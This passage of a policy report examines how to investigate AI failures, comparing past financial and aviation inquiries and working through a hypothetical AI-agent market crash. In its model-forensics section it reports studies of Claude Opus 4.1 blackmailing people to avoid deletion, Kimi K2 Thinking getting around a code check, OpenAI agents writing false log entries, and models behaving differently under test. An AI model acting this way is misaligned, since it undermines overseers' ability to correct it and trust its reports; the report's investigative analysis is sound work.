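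Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how agents broke in can help others do the same. This risk justifies withholding some details until the flaws are fixed, but it hardly justifies permanently exempting reports from public-records law, as California and Illinois do.

Legal exposure is probably the most serious problem. Hoefer points out that engineers can learn from a candid report what failed and when the company knew, but a plaintiff or prosecutor wants the same information. Companies may be overestimating the danger for now. Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Even so, a company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible.

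GovAI's safe harbour could help if it protected only the company's report, not the conduct it describes. Regulators and plaintiffs could not use the company's analysis against it but could still use the logs, much as federal law treats the NTSB's work. A company should lose the protection if it learns that a report is wrong and leaves it uncorrected, as Microsoft did with its theory about the stolen key.

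The cost of an independent investigation looks manageable. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it would cost considerably more than the six-day one at OpenAI. But even the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's $9.8 million is under 2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that these laws count as large. The government should probably pay, or at least collect the money from the whole industry, so that investigators don't depend on the company they are investigating.

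Finding investigators will be harder. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, concluded that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Anyone who understands AI systems well enough to investigate them can get a job building them, and will often have friends who already do. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though another writer went to California's Office of Emergency Services.

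New investigators could practice on smaller incidents, as a financial board's investigators could. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, so a permanent team would have plenty to work on.

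## What the investigations have in common and where they differ

Anyone designing a body to investigate AI failures has only a few past inquiries to learn from, and each worked differently.

| Inquiry | Who chose the investigators | Power to compel evidence | Raw records | Could the investigated party limit or edit the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial crisis commission | Party leaders in Congress | Yes, with some cross-party support | Millions of pages, but no full set of loan records | No |
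| Lehman examiner | Bankruptcy court | Yes | The firm's own computer systems | No |
| Iceland's commission | Parliament, which chose a judge, an ombudsman and an economist | Yes | The banks' loan books | No, but people it criticised could reply |
| British report on RBS | The regulator, checked by parliament's two reviewers | Yes | Extensive | Yes: the regulator wrote it, and RBS had to consent |
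| Flash crash report | The two market regulators | Yes | Every futures trade, but share orders only in pieces | Trading firms could not, but the regulators oversaw these markets |
| Washington air collision | A permanent agency | Yes | Flight recorders and radio recordings | No |
| OpenAI breach | OpenAI, by invitation | No | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Yes, both |

The reception of the findings varied just as much. The times below run from the event to the main report.

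| Inquiry | Time | Formal dissent | What later evidence changed | Did opponents accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial crisis commission | 28 months | Two, by four of ten members | Weakened Wallison's case against housing policy | No |
| Lehman examiner | 18 months | None (one examiner) | No major correction | The facts, mostly |
| Iceland's commission | 18 months | None | Loan findings stood, but a court cleared Haarde of three charges | The facts, but not the blame |
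| British report on RBS | 38 months | None | No major correction | Mostly |
| Flash crash report | 5 months | None | Added a spoofer, who probably mattered little | No |
| Washington air collision | 12 months | Members may dissent | Nothing so far | The causes, but not all the remedies |
| OpenAI breach | 6 weeks | None | Nothing so far | Critics disputed its independence more than its findings |

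### Which findings opponents accepted

The power to compel evidence is valuable, but it does not predict whether a report will be accepted. The financial crisis commission and the flash crash regulators both had this power, and both faced objections on the day they published. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not have it, yet its questions led Microsoft to correct a false public statement. Speed doesn't predict acceptance either, since the slowest report in the table, on RBS, met less resistance than the flash crash report.

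How members were chosen seems to matter more. Only the financial crisis commission had members picked by party leaders, and only it split into rival reports. But the NTSB also has members from different parties, so a mix of parties doesn't by itself lead to a split. NTSB members vote on a draft by permanent staff who have investigated many similar accidents, whereas the financial crisis commissioners had temporary staff and no agreed method.

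The kind of claim probably matters even more. Hardly anyone denied that Iceland's banks had lent heavily to their owners, or that a pressed microphone button had blocked a controller's warning, because records could settle those questions. People kept arguing about whether housing policy was essential to the 2008 crisis, and about how far one big order moved the market, because the answers depend on what would have happened otherwise. The NTSB has a good reputation partly because it attempts an easier task. It lists causes without estimating how much each one contributed.

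It also helps an investigation if the party being investigated cannot resist it. Lehman was bankrupt and the Icelandic state controlled the failed banks, whereas CME Group was still running the market where the flash crash began. A large AI company would probably survive a failure of its AI and still have lawyers and a press office to resist an investigation.

### What makes a commission influential

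The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 US commissions on national security and interviewed 209 people who had served on or dealt with them. He asked the interviewees to rate each commission's effect on policy from one to five, and also checked whether the government had adopted its main proposals within two years. The median score was 2.95, and the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 scored highest, at 4.61. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) discusses his results.

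Tama (2012), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, predicted that commissions would have more impact if they followed a crisis, were created by the executive branch, and had a narrow mandate. His evidence mostly supported this. Unanimity and energetic lobbying afterwards also helped, and political credibility mattered more than expertise. The financial crisis commission followed a crisis but lacked most of the other conditions. Its lack of influence fits the theory, although the timing of the Dodd-Frank Act would explain it just as well. The September 11 commission fits less well, because it got the highest score despite having a broad mandate from Congress.

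Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, doubted the scores. Some rested on only two interviews, and the median number of interviews was six. A commission on terrorism scored 3.08, above the median score, although the government had adopted none of its main proposals a year and a half later.

A bigger limitation here is that Tama measured whether governments followed commissions' recommendations, not whether the commissions were right. He wrote that a commission often works by "placing a veneer of bipartisan credibility over existing ideas", which would work equally well for a bad idea. After an AI failure, a panel of respected former senators might get its proposals through Congress without being able to tell a genuine log from a forged one. The obvious compromise is to put well-known people in charge and have experts do the work, but the experts need enough independence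 to contradict the people who hired them.

Even an accurate report may not end the argument. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell) argues that governments and their critics both use a crisis to escape blame, gain political strength and promote policies they support. They therefore compete to define what happened, who was responsible and what people should learn from it. *Understanding crisis exploitation* ('t Hart and Tindall) applied this theory to the economic meltdown of 2008 and pointed to the effect of emotive labels such as "crisis", "scandal" and "fiasco". Labels already differ in AI, where OpenAI called the July break-in an "incident" and Schneier called it an "attack".

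The theory explains why Iceland's parties could accept the same facts and still vote to protect their own ministers, but it can't show which explanation is correct.

### The limits of the comparison

Seven inquiries are too few to show which feature made the difference, especially when the table lists almost as many features as inquiries. The selection also favors well-known inquiries, so it is more likely to leave out ones that quietly did a decent job. The effects of an inquiry's design are also hard to separate from those of its circumstances, most obviously in Iceland. Only the RBS report comes close to a fair test, because the regulator stayed the same.

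Critics have also had much longer to find mistakes in the financial crisis commission's work (nearly 16 years) than in the OpenAI investigation (just over three months). The fact that they haven't found any in the OpenAI investigation yet is therefore only weak evidence that it was done well.

### How AI differs from finance in 2008

Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI model with one instruction changed, much as Volvo and Uber replayed the Tempe crash, but nobody can rerun September 2008 with Lehman rescued. They would need the version of the model involved in the failure, and many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Companies often update and retire models, and outsiders cannot run a closed model without permission. OpenAI made the main model in the July breach inaccessible within weeks, whereas investigators can still read a loan file from 2006.

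Fewer organizations also hold the records than in the case of American mortgages, where the evidence was scattered. A few AI developers hold the models, the training records and many of the logs, although a bank or fund using a model would have its own logs. Investigators could therefore obtain a great deal of evidence with one court order, but a single uncooperative company could also keep it from them. Bank supervisors kept their own files on firms such as Citigroup, but AI companies do not yet have resident examiners who would keep such files.

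Expertise is concentrated too, though the published evidence is less alarming than one might expect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. However, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

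These figures understate the companies' role. They count only funding that a paper acknowledges, so they can miss work by a company's own employees. The data end in 2022, before the boom in AI agents, and exclude NeurIPS, one of the field's biggest conferences, because the database did not cover it. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier estimate that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. Such ties do not prove bias, and neither did the ties of economists who advised banks before 2008. One difference is that researchers need a developer's permission to study an unreleased AI model, whereas economists could study mortgages without a bank's permission.

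### Do views of AI divide by party?

Most Americans in both parties are worried about AI and want more regulation of it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other polls have found similar results. In Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast, though the share was much larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%).

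Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that the two parties were similarly concerned about AI but differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows how quickly that gap had reversed. The figures are the percentages with little or no confidence, and each party includes people who lean towards it.

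| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, which most likely explains the reversal on government. If so, supporters of whichever party is out of power will tend to distrust an investigation run by the administration, however well it is done. The change in views of companies may matter more in the long run, because the gap grew from one point to twelve in two years. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar split in a separate poll on the reputations of AI companies.

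Opinion on AI also varies by age and sex. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In a September poll described by Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 42% said Republicans would handle AI better and 40% said Democrats would. But Republicans led by 14 points among men and trailed by 32 among voters under 30. In Labow's poll, where people could reject both parties, 39% did. Neither party had yet persuaded the public that it would handle AI better, whereas by 2011 each had a settled account of the financial crisis.

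### Divisions among experts

Experts are also divided, but not along party lines. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of the experts surveyed, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

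Researchers are also divided between AI safety, which focuses on controlling powerful systems, and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms and injustice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers and reported that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. This probably exaggerates the separation, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and 51% of authors with two or more papers had work that matched both the safety and ethics lists.

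The factions could easily interpret the same logs differently. After a breach like the one in July, someone who sees AI as a tool might blame a badly built test, while someone who sees it as an agent might blame the goals the model had learned. An ethics researcher might ask why managers were free to run the test. All three could be right, as could the competing explanations of the 2008 crisis.

More discussion may not bring the opposing sides together. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, concluded that people differed mainly in their causal models, their forecasts and their understanding of intelligence and control, not in their morals. It notes that months of structured debate between opposing experts in an earlier project produced little convergence. Those debates were mostly about the future, but investigators can at least ask each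 side to say beforehand what a rerun of the model would show if that side's explanation were correct.

### Who would contest an explanation?

AI companies and their investors already fund opposing political campaigns through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs in the 2026 elections at $79 million across 68 seats.

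Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI incident law, and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, writing before the election, put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the law.

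The donors got less for their money than they had hoped. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive general-election race, and the candidate lost. By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. But shaping the explanation of a disaster costs less than winning an election. It takes a few experts, a quick report and some sympathetic legislators, and both networks have an arm for each party.

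Companies would therefore probably contest an explanation of a large AI failure before the political parties did. The developer and its customer would dispute whether the customer had misused the model or the model itself was at fault. If the model were OpenAI's, Leading the Future would have reason to call the failure one firm's mistake, and Public First would have reason to call it proof that the rules were too weak. If it were Anthropic's, Public First would be in a much more awkward position. The parties could then adopt whichever explanation suited them, and the administration in office would have its own record to defend.

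Navigator Research found that the public most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. The public would presumably trust them most as investigators too, but these experts have the least access to the models and the logs.

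## A worked example: investigating a market crash involving AI agents

Financial regulators have been warning about AI in markets since well before any serious AI-driven crash. The 2010 flash crash showed how trading programs can worsen a fall in prices even when each one follows its instructions. A hypothetical crash can therefore help show how an inquiry would work and where it would get stuck.

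### What officials have warned about

The main worry is that many firms will trade using a few AI models from a few suppliers, and that the models will all react the same way before people can intervene. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warned that models with similar designs or training data could lead many firms to behave similarly. It added that some technology companies now supply both the models and the computers that run them.

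Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June 2026 that AI agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a market already under stress. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown.

All of this is conjecture, and officials have observed less. Breeden said in the same speech that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden (2026) had told Parliament three months earlier, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, though the risks could grow quickly. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that AI had made prices move together. But few of the authorities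 it surveyed collected data on the question, and no direct measure existed, so this finding is not very reassuring.

The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. This figure covers trading algorithms in general, and it does not mean that agents built on language models do most of the trading.

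The same article describes an experiment in which AI investors decided whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. Some used Q-learning, which meant learning by trial and error from their own gains and losses. These investors all pulled out, even when the fund was sound, because each default they experienced in training had lowered the value they put on staying.

Investors run by language models never left a sound fund. When the fund was only moderately healthy, so that leaving made sense only if others left too, copies of the same model with the same instructions formed different expectations and acted differently. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reran classic experiments on herd behaviour and found that language models made more rational decisions and herded less than people had.

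Investigators therefore can't assume that firms sharing a model will act alike. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market to study what makes language-model portfolio managers reach similar decisions (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

### A hypothetical crash

Suppose 100 firms run AI trading agents, most of them built on three models. On an afternoon between Christmas and New Year, when few people are buying, agents at 75 of the firms sell share index futures. Prices fall 12% by the close. Four investment funds fail, and pension funds and small investors lose heavily.

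Suppose also that a public investigator, separate from the market regulators, can demand records from exchanges, trading firms and AI developers. The example uses real methods, but the crash, the firms and the figures about them are invented.

### The first day

Within hours, the investigator orders the exchanges, trading firms and AI developers to preserve their evidence. The exchanges have the trading orders and the names of the accounts that placed them. The trading firms have their agents' instructions, reasoning and messages. The developers have the models, which may be the most urgent to preserve, because a developer can replace a model during routine maintenance without knowing that the investigation needs it.

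*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model's motives, says that investigators need at least the agent's full message history and a copy of the files it was working with. Trading agents also act on live prices, so investigators need a record of the prices each agent received and when it received them. An agent reacting to a price that was 90 seconds old could look irrational in the exchange's records.

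Investigators also need the error messages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer service agent that can't always reach a customer's order history and falls back on generic advice. A trading agent that lost contact with its firm's risk system might fall back on selling, and its list of trades alone would not show why.

Firms may also have records of human approvals. In final guidance published in October, the Financial Stability Board told firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person first, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). If a firm followed this guidance, investigators could see what the agent asked for and what a person allowed.

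To guard against later editing, the investigator computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every log (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and gives all the parties a copy. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system in which agents sign each command when they send it and list the earlier messages that prompted it. This would make it much easier to trace an order back through a firm's agents. It would not catch an agent that wrote a false entry, as some of OpenAI's did in July. The system also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages, but agents at competing firms mostly influence one another through prices.

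### Which firm used which model

The Financial Stability Board has suggested that authorities count the firms using each popular model, which would give investigators a starting point. But it also found that when banks buy a model and modify it, some call the result a third-party model and others call it internally developed. The investigator should therefore ask for specifics, such as the original model and version, any further training, the instructions given to the model, and the data suppliers.

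The inquiry should also question the 25 firms that did not sell. Suppose 40 firms used a model called A, and 30 of them sold. If 45 of the other 60 firms also sold, the rate was 75% in both groups, so these figures give no sign that A made firms more likely to sell. An inquiry that questioned only the sellers could easily miss this.

Equal totals do not rule out Model A as a cause, because firms on other models may have sold only after prices began to fall. Suppose 24 of the 40 Model A firms (60%) sold in the first ten seconds, compared with 6 of the other 60 (10%). That would be good reason to look harder at the model, although the Model A firms may have had something else in common, such as the same news service.

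### Facts first, then predictions

After about a month, the investigator publishes a report on the facts, with no section on causes. It covers the order of events, how much each type of firm sold, which models the firms used and how many buyers there were. Trading firms will object that rivals could work out their positions from the report. Leaving out names and waiting a few weeks should address most of this concern.

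The investigator then invites the developers, the trading firms and the exchanges to submit their explanations. Each explanation must include a prediction that a test could prove wrong.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Model A was prone to sell | Agents sell less often when another model gets the same instructions and data |
| A false news story set the agents off | Agents on every model sell less often without the story |
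| The firms' own risk limits forced the sales | Agents sell less often when the limits are looser |
| Training had taught the agents to panic | Agents sell even when the news is good |
| Too few people were buying | The same orders would have moved prices much less on a normal day |

The fourth prediction comes from the Q-learning investors, which went on leaving sound funds whatever information they received.

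The parties also have to agree on exactly what each test will change. "A normal day" could mean the average of the past month or the busiest day of the year, and using the busiest day would make thin trading look much more important. They are more likely to agree on a definition before anyone has seen the results.

### Finding out why an agent sold

Suppose one agent wrote, just before selling, that other agents were probably about to sell. That expectation may be why it sold, or it might have sold anyway. Model forensics, the subject of *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, is the investigation of why a model did something. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, describes reading the model's chain of thought for hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. Here, investigators could delete every mention of other traders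 from the agent's instructions and count how often it still sold.

The second step is essential. In one experiment described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion, which looked like an attempt to save itself. The prompt had told it to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. Another group found that the sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone. Someone who had read only the reasoning would probably have got the cause wrong.

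A more complete investigation concerned the model Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers asked it to add an automatic check to some software, but the check blocked the model's own work because the existing code was full of errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as the researchers expected if it was avoiding effort. They also reasoned that if it sincerely thought the errors should stay, it would sometimes recommend leaving them when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

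The researchers then tested whether the model knew its user would disapprove of its cheating. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, expecting it to choose a narrow review more often after cheating if it knew this. Cheating did not make it more likely to choose a narrow review. They concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of anything worse, but they admitted it might have found the test confusing or realised it was being tested.

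Nobody can observe a model's true motive, so *Model Incrimination* relies on independent experiments that point to the same answer. This standard is reasonable but slow to meet. An inquiry could not apply it to 75 firms' agents and would have to choose a few, preferably the biggest early sellers and some that did not sell.

An agent's motive matters more for assigning blame and choosing repairs than for explaining the size of the crash. Clearer instructions might fix an agent that misread its risk limit, but one that knew its firm would object and sold anyway needs much stronger controls. Investigators also have to be careful about assuming that agents have human motives. According to The Express Tribune, the Financial Stability Board dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans".

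### What replays can't reproduce

Since a model's behavior varies from run to run, one replay proves very little. Suppose an agent sells in 12 of 20 runs with its original instructions and in 9 of 20 with one line removed. The rates are 60% and 45%, but with so few runs, chance could easily produce a gap of 15 points. Even with 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on the gap would be about 14 points. The investigator would need several hundred of each to be confident that the line affected how often the agent sold.

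For an exact replay, Du and Chen require the same model weights, fixed random settings and an otherwise idle server that runs one replay at a time, because processing several requests together can change how the computer rounds numbers. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, they use repeated runs and a statistical estimate instead. If the developer has deleted the model, investigators can test its successor, but the results are evidence about a different model.

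The outside world is also hard to restore, because an agent may have read web pages that have since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using another language model to imitate the missing services, but this adds another possible source of error. An agent might also notice that the market is fake, and Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

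The biggest difficulty in investigating a crash, as with the 2010 flash crash, is that traders react to one another. Feeding an agent the recorded prices shows whether it would have sold, but not how far the market would have fallen. To estimate the fall, investigators have to run all the important agents together in a simulated market, with assumptions about how people and simpler programs would have responded. Those assumptions would come mostly from ordinary days, so they may not hold in a crash.

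The investigator should give the same records to at least two independent outside teams, under confidentiality agreements, and have each build its own simulation. If one team finds that Model A hardly mattered and another finds that it caused most of the fall, the public should be told that they disagree.

Outsiders may also find evidence that needs no simulation. The Financial Stability Board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume and price swings were associated with ChatGPT outages. If Model A had gone offline for ten minutes during the crash, comparing those minutes with the ones around them could be more convincing than any simulation.

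### Dividing up the fall

Suppose the simulations work and the investigator uses them to test the two leading explanations, shared models and thin trading. In simulations without shared models, the firms use a wide variety of models, and in those without thin trading, there are as many buyers as on an average day.

| Simulated market | Fall in prices |
|---|---|
| Both shared models and thin trading | 12% |
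| Without shared models | 5% |
| Without thin trading | 4% |
| Without either | 2% |

The exchange, which would like to avoid questions about why there were so few buyers, can say that shared models made the fall 7 points worse. Model A's developer can say that thin trading made it 8 points worse. Both statements are true, but they add up to 15 points, more than the whole fall, and removing both factors reduces the fall by only 10 points. The totals differ because 5 of the points appeared only when both factors were present, and each side has counted all 5.

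Each side could even produce a complete account that correctly adds up to 10 points. The exchange removes shared models first, which saves 7 points, and then thin trading, which saves another 3. The developer removes thin trading first, which saves 8, and then shared models, which saves another 2.

A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Shared models get the average of 7 and 2, which is 4.5 points, and thin trading gets the average of 8 and 3, which is 5.5. These add up to 10, and neither factor explains the remaining 2 points of the fall.

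Averaging is a choice by the investigator, because it gives each factor half of the 5 points that needed both, and nothing in the market requires an equal split. If the investigator instead divided those 5 points in proportion to what each factor did by itself (2 points for shared models and 3 for thin trading), the totals would be 4 points for shared models and 6 for thin trading.

The answer also depends on how the investigator lists the factors. Suppose trading was thin only because it was a holiday and some dealers had switched off their systems, and either one alone would have left trading normal. If the investigator counts these as two factors, the same averaging rule assigns about 3.7 points to shared models and about 6.3 to the holiday and the switched-off systems together. Model A's developer would have cut its share by almost a fifth by getting the holiday listed separately.

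Du and Chen use a different rule, which scores each cause from 0 to 1 without requiring the scores to add up to a fixed total. They designed it for commands passed between agents, but it can be adapted to this example. If the harm is defined as a fall of at least 10%, both factors score 1, because removing either would have prevented it. If the harm is a fall of at least 3%, both score a half, because preventing it would have required removing both. For a fall of at least 5%, thin trading scores 1 and shared models score 0. The rule avoids an artificial split, but the lawyers would then dispute which threshold to use.

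The ranking of the two factors is also unreliable. Thin trading is one point ahead under the Shapley value only because the fall was 5% in one simulation and 4% in another. An error of one point could make the two factors equal, and simulations of a crash will almost certainly have larger errors than that.

The final report should therefore give all four simulated falls, with the range the teams found for each. If it also divides the fall between the two factors, it should name the rule it used and show how another rule would divide it. Its main finding would be that shared models and thin trading together did far more damage than either would have done alone, since shared models alone would have caused a 4% fall and thin trading alone a 5% fall.

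A court dividing up damages might still want to know each factor's share of the fall, but regulators could decide what to fix without knowing it. Fixing either factor alone would have prevented more than half of the fall, and fixing the other as well would have prevented only another 2 or 3 points. Regulators could reasonably start with whichever was cheaper to fix.
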